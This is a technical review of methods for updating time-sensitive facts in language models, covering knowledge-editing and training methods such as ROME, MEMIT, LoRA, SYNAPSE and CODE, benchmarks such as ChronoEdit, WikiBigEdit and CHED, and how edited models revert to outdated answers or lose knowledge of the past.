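ChronoEdit includes the dates needed to test a model's knowledge of past facts. It lists Diess as Volkswagen's chief executive from April 2018 to 31 August 2022 and Blume from 1 September 2022. The questions Ge and colleagues print all ask for the "current" chief executive, although they could have used these dates to ask who ran Volkswagen in 2020.

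The locality test uses only facts that are supposed never to change. A model that named Blume as chief executive for every year since 2018 could therefore get full marks for the new answer without losing any for locality. LoRA's high scores don't show whether the model kept any of the earlier answers.

Some of the training examples might encourage overwriting. In one, the instruction is to update a statement about the current chief executive, the input is "Herbert Diess" and the correct output is "Oliver Blume". This teaches the model to replace one name with the other. The word "current" may be enough to prevent the change from affecting answers about 2020, but nobody has checked.

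The locality scores have other problems. Ge and colleagues report none for the unedited model, ROME or MEMIT, so the table shows only that LoRA damaged unchanging facts less than training all the weights did. The example they give of an unchanging fact is that Volkswagen's commercial vehicle division has its headquarters in Hanover, but ChronoEdit lists headquarters among the relations that change.

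Other training studies have the same gap. *When to Review* (2026) tests a training schedule on changed and unchanged Wikipedia facts, but it measures how well the model predicts the object of an undated triple. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) introduces EvolvingQA, a test set built from monthly changes to Wikipedia, which goes further and makes forgetting a goal. Each question about a changed fact has an updated and an outdated answer, and the ideal score for the outdated answer is zero. That is reasonable for a question about the present, but the test set has no questions about earlier months, so a model that has completely lost the old fact gets the ideal score.

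### What happens to the past when training follows the calendar

In *Specialists Learn Faster*, Zhao and Zhu (2026) used dated questions to test whether models knew earlier answers. They invented 25,000 people and wrote short records of their lives from 2000 to 2024, such as who employed each person in 2010. They trained small models, with 110 to 682 million weights, from scratch on these records. Some models saw each person's records in date order, and others saw the same records shuffled.

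The order of the training records made a large difference. The model tracked through date-ordered training learned the facts from each period, then forgot them as training moved on, and repeated this on every pass through the data. The model trained on shuffled records answered well for all the years tested. In both cases, every record began with the year, so dates in the text weren't enough to prevent the forgetting.

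Zhao and Zhu explain this by how much the year helps the model predict the answer. Let *V* be the answer, *I* the person and attribute, and *Y* the year. The benefit of knowing the year is

$$R = H(V\mid I)-H(V\mid I,Y)$$

where *H* is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, in bits. In a short stretch of date-ordered records, a person nearly always has the same employer, so the model can ignore the year and still predict well. There, *R* was at most 0.01 bits per record. In a shuffled stretch, the same person might work for two companies in neighbouring records, and only the year tells them apart. *R* was then 0.69 bits.

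This matters for updating because news arrives in order of date. A company that trains its model on each month's changes recreates the conditions under which the small models forgot. Mixing in older records may help. When Zhao and Zhu shuffled the records from before 2021 and left only the later ones in date order, the model did well on dated questions about the past and undated questions about the present.

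They also tried this on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. The training data were real facts whose answers change over the years, such as the head coach of Tottenham Hotspur. Accuracy on undated questions about the present rose from 42% to 98%. But for facts whose history the training mix left out, the model lost about 25% of the past answers it had previously got right. Training didn't supply those answers again, so this figure directly measures how well the model retained history.

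The LoRA experiment by Liu and colleagues points to a similar net loss, 24% of the correct answers about the time before 2024. LoRA preserved more knowledge of the past than ROME or MEMIT, but those two methods had damaged the model more generally, so the result is weak evidence of how training compares with an edit that works well.

When Zhao and Zhu changed a single person's employer after the main training, they measured forgetting only on facts about other people, so their results don't show whether the model could still name that person's previous employers.

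### SYNAPSE trains against the outdated answer

Zheng and colleagues, who built ParallelEvents, also developed a training method called SYNAPSE. It has three stages, and the numbers here are for adding 542 facts:

1. **Read the news.** GPT-4.1 writes 210 articles about the invented events, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token.
2. **Compare answers.** GPT-4.1 writes about 28,000 questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The preferred answer usually reasons its way to the new fact. The rejected one is outdated, invented or a needless refusal. If a question can't be answered from the facts, refusing is preferred to inventing.
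3. **Protect other abilities.** The model trains on 28,000 general examples of better and worse answers.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here π is the model's probability for an answer to question *x*, π_ref is the probability before this stage, and *y_w* and *y_l* are the preferred and rejected answers. The constant β sets the strength of the preference, and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls when either the new answer becomes more likely or the outdated answer becomes less likely.

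Training should make the outdated answer less likely for questions about the present, but it could also make that answer less likely for questions about the past, where it is still correct. The recipe for the event data includes no pairs in which the earlier answer is preferred for an earlier date, and Zheng and colleagues don't test questions about the past.

For new facts, SYNAPSE works well. This table compares it with the average of two methods, ICE and IKE, that put the facts in the prompt. Accuracy is in per cent:

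| Model | Facts in the prompt | SYNAPSE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | 63.32 | 73.67 | 10.35 |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion) | 57.73 | 64.92 | 7.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion) | 53.73 | 79.07 | 25.34 |
| Average | 58.26 | 72.55 | 14.29 |

Zheng and colleagues report a gain of 14.23 points in their abstract and 14.32 in their introduction, and neither figure exactly matches their table. The choice of baseline matters more than this discrepancy. The introduction names MeLLo as the baseline, but MeLLo belongs to a group of methods that averaged only 17%, so the gain over it must be much larger. The gain over IKE at its best setting is about 9 points for Llama and 5 for Olmo, which is smaller than the gain in the table.

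ROME, MEMIT, WISE and AlphaEdit all scored below 10% on Llama. Many of the facts concern things the model has never encountered, such as Typhoon Kael, so this isn't a fair test of replacing one office-holder with another. Ordinary fine-tuning methods averaged only 12%, so further training doesn't automatically work either. SYNAPSE is slow, taking about 26 hours to write the data and train on 542 facts, or nearly three minutes per fact, while LoRA needed less than two seconds per fact on ChronoEdit.

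The effect on general knowledge was modest. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama's score fell from 44.46% to 43.76%, Gemma's from 38.89% to 36.49% and Olmo's from 40.94% to 37.36%. Without the third stage, Llama's fell to 40.35%. Adding more facts also lowered scores further, and with 1,536 facts Llama scored 41.83% even with the general examples.

A more sensitive test measured changes in the probability of 151 answers about real historical events, all of which the base model had considered likely. After SYNAPSE, 69% of the answers were less likely, and the typical probability per token was about 63% of its original value. After ordinary fine-tuning, 95% were less likely, and the typical probability per token was about 44% of its original value. A less likely answer can still be the model's first choice, so these figures don't show how many facts the model forgot. The questions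 were also unrelated to the new events, so the test doesn't cover answers that the training had replaced.

A smaller experiment shows how far preference training can spread. Zheng and colleagues taught Llama 100 invented changes from a corrected version of MQuAKE, with the original facts as rejected answers. They then asked about the same or similar subjects, choosing questions whose answers should have stayed the same:

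| Training pairs | Unseen questions the changes affect | Questions that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00% | 54.13% |
| Changed facts only | 76.00% | 10.04% |
| Changed and unchanged facts | 77.00% | 52.07% |

Training only on the changes corrupted most of the neighbouring answers. Adding examples of what should stay the same prevented almost all of it without making the changes harder to learn. The same approach might work for dates, using pairs in which the preferred answer is Diess for 2020 and Blume for 2023. The test would then need facts whose earlier answers were not in the training data.

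### Half a million updates

Real updates keep coming, so a method also has to cope with what it has already added. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, tested this with WikiBigEdit, which has 506,035 question-answer pairs based on changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. They applied them in eight steps to five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The results for ROME, MEMIT and WISE in this table come from the first 10,000 updates to Llama 2:

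| Method | What happened as updates accumulated |
|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | The model collapsed within a few hundred updates |
| WISE | Accuracy sank back to its starting level within 10,000 updates |
| LoRA | Worked well for about 100,000 updates, then fell to its starting level or below |
| LoRA with merging | Started behind plain LoRA but overtook it after about 100,000 updates |
| Retrieval | Best overall, but up to twice as slow to answer |

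Merging blends each step's newly trained LoRA weights with the previous ones, here with a coefficient of 0.25. This limited forgetting so well that later training sometimes improved answers from earlier steps.

Retrieval answered the original questions almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because its store contained them with their answers. It also got 78.64% of reworded questions right. But its accuracy on older reworded questions fell as the store grew, because it retrieved more irrelevant entries.

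Training's advantage depends on the model learning many facts together. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment that taught a model twenty facts one at a time. When the training for each fact repeated a single statement, final accuracy on the first nineteen facts was 1%. Varied examples raised accuracy considerably, but it stayed below 50%.

WikiBigEdit is a good test of volume but a weak test of dated facts. Many of its "changes" are additions to Wikidata about things that didn't change in 2024, such as who supervised the medieval scholar Omar Khayyám. Only 10,409 pairs, about 2%, have a date. Thede and colleagues also removed every subject and relation with more than one object, which could exclude many offices, since Wikidata lists former holders alongside the current one. Their locality questions cover similar facts that stayed the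 same, so they again don't test earlier answers.

### Numbers are harder than names

Kim and colleagues found that changed numbers and dates were the hardest facts to update. They trained T5-large, a model with 737 million weights, on Wikipedia as of February 2023 and then on each month's changes up to August. In one typical change, Azerbaijan went from 88th to 91st in a ranking of human development. When they trained all the weights, the model got almost none of the changed numbers and dates right in any month.

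This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model did badly on every kind of change. It gave the updated answer to only 2% to 3% of all questions about changed facts, about the same as before the monthly training. It had also rarely known the outdated answers, so the training had little to replace.

Kim and colleagues did find a possible reason why changed facts are hard to learn. The gradient, which determines how training adjusts the weights, was much smaller for text with an updated fact than for text with a completely new one. They suggest that the updated text looks too much like what the model has already learned. A formula from Zhao and Zhu shows why a small gradient would matter. The number of training steps before the new answer overtakes the old one is roughly

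$$N\approx\frac{D}{\eta\,A\,\lVert g_0\rVert_1}$$

*D* is the model's initial preference for the old answer, η is the learning rate, *A* is a fitted constant and ‖g₀‖₁ is the size of the first gradient. If the gradient is half as large, the update takes about twice as many steps. Across 18 small models, the predicted and observed numbers of steps had a correlation of 0.91. The formula is only approximate for individual models. In one comparison, it implies that date-ordered training should halve the number of steps, but the number fell only from 73 to 53.

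SYNAPSE provides newer evidence that numbers are difficult, although it involves new numbers rather than changed ones. Of the questions that IKE answered correctly and SYNAPSE didn't, 64% involved a number, such as a typhoon's exact wind speed. Adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt raised SYNAPSE's accuracy on Llama's single-fact questions from 87.5% to 98.5%.

For a sporting record, training may therefore teach a model the new holder but not the exact time. A model trained on many articles about Sabastian Sawe's marathon could name him reliably and still misstate his time of 1:59:30 by a few seconds, so looking up the time is safer.

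## Why does an edited model still give outdated answers?

An edit can also fail in the opposite way. The new answer is in place, but the earlier one comes back as if it were still current. An edit changes how the model responds to a limited range of prompts, and other prompts can still lead to the earlier answer. After an edit from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, this can happen in four ways:

| What brings the earlier answer back | Example | Outdated reply |
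|---|---|---|
| A reworded question | "Who leads the United States?" | Joe Biden |
| Text before the question | A sentence about Biden, then "The president of the United States is" | Joe Biden |
| A longer answer | "Describe the United States and name its president." | Donald Trump, then a denial, then Joe Biden |
| A question about a dependent fact | "Who is the president's wife?" | Jill Biden |

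### Unedited models do this too

A model can prefer an outdated answer even when it has learned the newer one. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, tested four unedited models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 8,746 real handovers between political leaders, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They kept the cases in which the model gave the newer name a reasonably high probability when the question included a date. When the question had no date, the model gave the earlier name a higher probability than the newer one in 4.1% to 10.3% of these cases, depending on the model. The rate reached 23.5% for heads of state.

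Adding a one-line date prefix restored the newer name in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. These rates partly reflect how the cases were selected, because a case counted as a conflict only if the model already favoured the newer name when asked a dated question.

Whether a model gives an outdated answer also depends on the question's format. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test based on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier research in which models often picked the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one in free text. *ViAdminShift* itself tests models that are already in use.

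A model's confidence doesn't reveal which answers are outdated. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of six models to predict whether an answer had changed since the model's cutoff. It scored 0.80 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency scored 0.49 to 0.56. A model's training data can't include changes that happened after its cutoff, so the classifier probably detects signs that a fact was likely to change. The classifier could help someone editing a model choose which facts to check.

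### Updating facts that were really out of date

In *DyKnow*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2024) asked 24 models about 130 facts, such as countries' leaders and athletes' clubs, using three wordings for each. They took the right answers from Wikidata on 18 December 2023. GPT-J gave the current answer to at least one wording for 41% of the facts, and only outdated or irrelevant answers for the rest.

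They then tried to update the outdated facts in four models. The scores are the harmonic mean of success on the original and the reworded questions, in per cent:

| Model | Facts to update | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54 | 17 | 33 | 4 | 49 |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11 | 83 | 0 | 97 |
| Llama 2 Chat (7 billion weights) | 48 | 4 | 77 | 36 | 18 |
| Mistral Instruct (7 billion) | 41 | 0 | 0 | – | 92 |

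MEMIT fails on GPT-J mostly when questions are reworded. It succeeded on 71% of reworded questions, and the harmonic mean of its scores on original and reworded questions was 83%, which implies a score close to 100% on the original questions.

Other low scores have different causes. Mistral produced only special tokens after ROME or MEMIT, so those edits broke the model. ROME also made its edits one after another in the same weights, which is known to cause damage. IKE did well on two models, but someone has to supply the right fact with every question.

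The scores don't distinguish failures where the model gave the earlier answer from those where it gave some third answer. All the questions were undated and in the present tense, so the scores also don't show how the edits affected the models' knowledge of the past.

### When the conversation mentions the earlier answer

An edited model may answer correctly when a question is asked by itself but not when it comes in the middle of a conversation. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi et al., 2025) introduces a test called CHED to measure this. CHED takes 21,782 invented fact changes from CounterFact and adds short sentences, written by GPT-4o mini, before the prompts. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, the sentence might mention basketball or a related word such as FIBA, the international basketball federation.

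These are the results for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 after 1,000 edits, in per cent. CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method:

| The added sentence mentions | Unedited | MEMIT | CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added sentence | 1.3 | 90.9 | 92.4 |
| The subject | 1.1 | 86.4 | 89.0 |
| The earlier answer | 0.4 | 46.4 | 55.4 |
| Something related to the earlier answer | 0.9 | 72.7 | 83.1 |
| The new answer | 40.1 | 93.6 | 95.1 |

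A reply passes only if its first 50 tokens contain the new answer and don't mention the earlier one, so "Jordan plays soccer, but he used to play basketball" would fail. Adding a sentence about basketball makes such a reply more likely, so the fall from 90.9% to 46.4% probably exaggerates how often the model presented the earlier answer as current. The fall to 72.7% is easier to interpret because the sentence added in that case doesn't contain the earlier answer.

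Without any editing, Llama gave the new answer in 40.1% of the tests only because the preceding sentence contained it. This shows that nearby words can push a model toward either the old answer or the new one.

The effect was stronger when the sentence came from the user. In a separate test that checked only the first ten tokens, MEMIT's success rate was 86.5% when sentences related to the earlier answer were part of the text the model was continuing, and 73.9% when they were in a user's message.

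CoRE extends MEMIT by searching for the new value with several openings that contain the subject, the earlier answer and the new answer. It also penalises differences between the hidden states that these openings produce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}=\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

Here *h* is the hidden state at layer ℓ with opening *i* or *j*, *L* is the number of layers, *D* is the length of the hidden state and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

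This penalty could harm edits to dated facts. A date such as "In 2023" is also text before the prompt, so an edit that makes the answer depend less on earlier text might also make it depend less on the date. CHED doesn't test dated questions, so its scores can't show whether this happens.

Newer CHED results are much higher, but they aren't directly comparable with those of Park and colleagues. *SUIT* (2025) reports an average of 91.0% for AlphaEdit and 93.7% for its own method. The comparison is unreliable because *SUIT* also reports 73.6% for MEMIT when the added sentence mentions the earlier answer, while Park and colleagues measured 46.4%.

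### How the earlier answer gets back in

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, studied what happens inside an edited model. They put one of three kinds of text before the edit prompt: a question such as "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", a Wikipedia summary of the earlier answer, or the earlier answer repeated several times. Llama 3 edited with AlphaEdit returned to the earlier answer in 34.5% of cases after the question and 72.5% after the summary.

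Xie and colleagues kept only cases in which a model edited with ROME, MEMIT or MEND had already gone back to the earlier answer, so these rates don't measure how often edited models fail in general.

To find the cause, the researchers copied hidden states from a run with the added text into a run without it. At the subject's last token, the added text weakened the new answer in the early layers but did little to strengthen the old one. The old answer entered later, through attention heads that pass information to the prompt's last token. Switching off the most important of these heads in Llama 3 edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%.

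This fits the design of locate-and-edit methods, which change MLP blocks in earlier layers but not the later attention heads. However, the added texts contain the earlier answer, so the heads may partly be copying it from the prompt. CHED's related words are better evidence that the model also retrieves the earlier answer from its weights.

### Answers that contradict themselves

An edited model can contradict itself in a long answer in ways that a short answer would not reveal. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, Li and colleagues used EMMET, a method that makes ROME-style edits in batches, to update Scotland's head of government from Nicola Sturgeon to Humza Yousaf in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. When asked to describe Scotland and choose between the two names, the edited model described Yousaf as the current head of government, then answered that he was not First Minister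 and chose Sturgeon.

Li and colleagues call this self-refutation. A reply counts if it states the new answer, explicitly denies it and doesn't return to it. The self-refutation rate is the share of edits with at least one such reply, among edits for which the model gives the new answer to a direct question. These are the rates for real changes, from the two-step part of MQuAKE-T, in per cent:

| Method | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) |
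|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| EMMET | 4.2 | 17.3 |
| AlphaEdit | 5.4 | 30.1 |
| WISE | 9.5 | 33.7 |
| AdaLoRA (a variant of LoRA) | 16.4 | 20.1 |
| CODE | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CODE, the method Li and colleagues propose, almost eliminates the problem. AlphaEdit and WISE both have their highest rates on Qwen and much lower rates on Llama. Some of the Qwen failures may be due to general damage to the model. In one printed reply, Qwen with WISE repeats the name Isaac Herzog several times before denying that he is Israel's head of state.

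The scoring also makes the rates look high. Li and colleagues ask about each edit in several ways, including questions that offer both answers in different orders, and count the edit as a failure if any reply is bad. If each of four replies had an independent 5% chance of self-refutation, 18.5% of edits would fail.

The results don't include a rate for the unedited models. Both had already learned many of MQuAKE-T's changes, so they might have contradicted themselves when asked the same questions before any edit. CODE's 0.5% can't come from 96 separate edits, because a single failure would be 1.0%, so the test must count some edits more than once. It therefore covers fewer different changes than the percentages suggest.

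### What happens when a model is forced to give the new answer?

Li and colleagues argue that self-refutation comes from inserting a fact on its own, however well the edit works. To test this, they made unedited models begin their replies with "The answer is" and an invented new answer. Qwen then contradicted that answer in 95.6% of cases. For example, after being made to say that the actress Kelly McGillis was a citizen of Austria, it called this incorrect and said she was American. When the prompt included an explanation of why the fact had changed, the rate fell to 6.6%.

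The 95.6% is weak evidence about editing. The forced answer contradicts what the unedited model learned, so the model should correct it. An edit changes the weights, which can affect the rest of the reply as well as its first words. Li and colleagues treat the forced answer as an ideal edit, but real edits led to less self-refutation. On the two-step questions about invented changes, Qwen's self-refutation rates ranged from 25.9% to 74.5% across the five ordinary methods in the table.

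The fall to 6.6% isn't surprising either, since the account in the prompt identifies the new answer as right. It would be more useful to know whether training can have the same effect once the account is removed.

### CODE trains on the reason for the change

CODE uses two copies of the model. The teacher is the unedited model, and its prompt includes a short article that explains the change. The student is given only the question, and training makes its answers more like the teacher's.

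1. **Learn from a good explanation.** The teacher writes several explanations *z* in response to a question *q*. CODE selects the one that makes the new answer o* most likely, using the average log-probability of the answer's tokens:

$$r(z)=\frac{1}{|o^*|}\sum_j \log \pi_{\text{pre}}(o^*_j\mid q,z,o^*_{<j})$$

   Here π_pre gives the unedited model's probabilities. The student then trains on this explanation and the answer, using LoRA.

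2. **Correct the student's own replies.** The student writes a reply *y* without seeing the article *N*. At each token, CODE compares the student's probabilities for the next token, π_θ, with those of the teacher, π_T, and reduces the difference:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,N,y_{<t})\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q,y_{<t})\big)$$

*D*_KL measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. This stage trains the student on the kind of text it writes, including replies that have started to go wrong.

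Both training stages are needed. On two-step questions about invented changes, Llama got 67.0% right after the full training, 12.0% without the first stage and 5.0% without the second. A low self-refutation rate doesn't mean that an edit has worked. Without the first stage, Llama's rate was just 0.9%, but it got only 10.9% of the individual steps right.

Removing the article from both stages raised self-refutation from 5.8% to 54.4% on Qwen and from 6.5% to 22.7% on Llama. This is the best evidence that the article helps. But each article states the new answer, rejects the earlier one and gives a reason for the change, and the experiment doesn't show which of these matters. For an ordinary succession, a sentence such as "Humza Yousaf succeeded Nicola Sturgeon in March 2023" might work just as well.

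The training takes 569 seconds for a single fact on one graphics card, but only 55 seconds per fact in a batch of 90.

### Successions are different from invented changes

One invented change moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and another makes Australia the country where cricket was created. Such changes clash with what a model has learned far more than an ordinary succession does. When AlphaEdit was used on Llama, the self-refutation rate was 29.4% for the two-step invented changes and 5.4% for the real ones. Some of the difference is probably due to Llama having already learned the real changes.

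The cricket edit also changes a fact about the past, so a consistent model should no longer give England as an answer at all. In a succession, however, the earlier answer "merely ceases to be current", as Huang and colleagues put it. A good reply about Scotland can therefore say that Yousaf took over from Sturgeon and that Sturgeon was First Minister in 2020.

A true statement about the past shouldn't count as self-refutation, because the instructions for the judging model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, exclude replies that fit the new answer into a consistent account. The judge could still misclassify a sentence such as "Yousaf was not First Minister in 2020".

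Li and colleagues' tests don't include questions about specific past dates, so, as with SYNAPSE, the training could have removed the earlier answer for the years when it was right. The training could also have helped preserve that answer, because an article about a succession normally names the previous holder.

A language model wrote the articles even for the real changes, with instructions to invent a plausible reason for each change. CODE could therefore teach a model the right successor but a false account of how that person took office. Li and colleagues suggest using real news reports instead, which would avoid this problem.

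### The president changes, but the president's wife doesn't

When one fact is edited, the answers to questions about related facts often should change too. *Outdated Issue Aware Decoding for Reasoning Questions on Edited Knowledge* (2024) gives an example in which an edit replaces Paris with London. When asked for the country, the edited model should say England but still says France. The model may have learned the link to France separately, in which case changing the city doesn't affect that link.

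After an edit changes the US president from Biden to Trump, *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* expects the model to give new answers for both the president's spouse and the vice-president. A model that knows Melania Trump is married to Donald Trump can work out the new spouse from the edit, but not the new vice-president, which is a separate fact that changed on the same day. If the model still names Kamala Harris, it may need a second edit.

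Some of the paper's other expected answers don't follow from the edit. One rule assumes that spouses have the same nationality, so changing the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship is supposed to change her husband's. But spouses can have different nationalities, so a model that left his unchanged could be right.

The paper reports a gap of up to 24% between edited and dependent facts, but its scores on MQuAKE-T are too low to be informative. After ROME edits, none of the GPT-2 models gave an exact match even for the edited facts.

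Li and colleagues' results are more useful here. These are the shares of MQuAKE-T's multi-step questions answered correctly, in per cent:

| Model and question | Unedited | AdaLoRA | CODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, two steps | 52.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama 3.1, three steps | 59.5 | 79.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, two steps | 60.8 | 76.3 | 79.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, three steps | 64.0 | 72.5 | 76.0 |

CODE is only slightly better than AdaLoRA on three of the four tests and clearly worse on the fourth. For real changes, its main advantage is that the model contradicts itself less often.

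### Every step needs the right date

All these questions ask about the present. A dated question can have a different right answer at each step, and the edit shouldn't change any of them. Mousavi and colleagues list Cristiano Ronaldo's clubs as Real Madrid from 2009, Juventus from 2018, Manchester United from 2021 and Al-Nassr from 2023. Suppose an edit has updated his club to Al-Nassr, and someone asks, "Who coached Ronaldo's club in March 2020?" If *A* gives the right answer for a subject, relation and time, the question requires

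$$A\big(A(\text{Ronaldo},\text{club},t_1),\;\text{coach},\;t_2\big),\qquad t_1=t_2=\text{March 2020}$$

Using the present at either step gives the wrong result:

| Date used for the club | Date used for the coach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | March 2020 | Maurizio Sarri, the right answer |
| March 2020 | Today | Juventus's present coach |
| Today | March 2020 | The coach Al-Nassr had in 2020 |
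| Today | Today | Al-Nassr's present coach |

A model can store both of Ronaldo's clubs and still answer incorrectly. It can also get the club right and the coach wrong, which a score for the final answer alone wouldn't show. A test should check each step and include the same question about both the present and the past. MQuAKE-T contains only questions about the present, and TEMPLE-MQA applies one period to all the steps.

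### A store can bring old facts back too

Keeping the facts outside the model doesn't prevent this failure. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) describes a test with 130 cases in which a memory system reads an old fact, then its replacement, then the old fact again. This could happen if the system came across an old article. The replacement is still the right answer. Results are in per cent:

| System | Right answer | Outdated answer |
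|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 53.1 | 46.9 |
| Retrieval that favours the latest entry | 6.9 | 73.9 |
| Memory that tracks changes | 10.8 | 88.5 |
| The same memory with a guard | 97.7 | 0.8 |

Without the guard, the memory treated the repeated old statement as a new change. The guard stops a replaced answer from becoming current again just because it reappears. This works when the system has reread an old source, but it would be wrong when the old answer has become true again, as when Donald Trump returned to office after Biden. The statements come in the same order in both cases, so the system needs information about when each statement was true to tell the cases apart.
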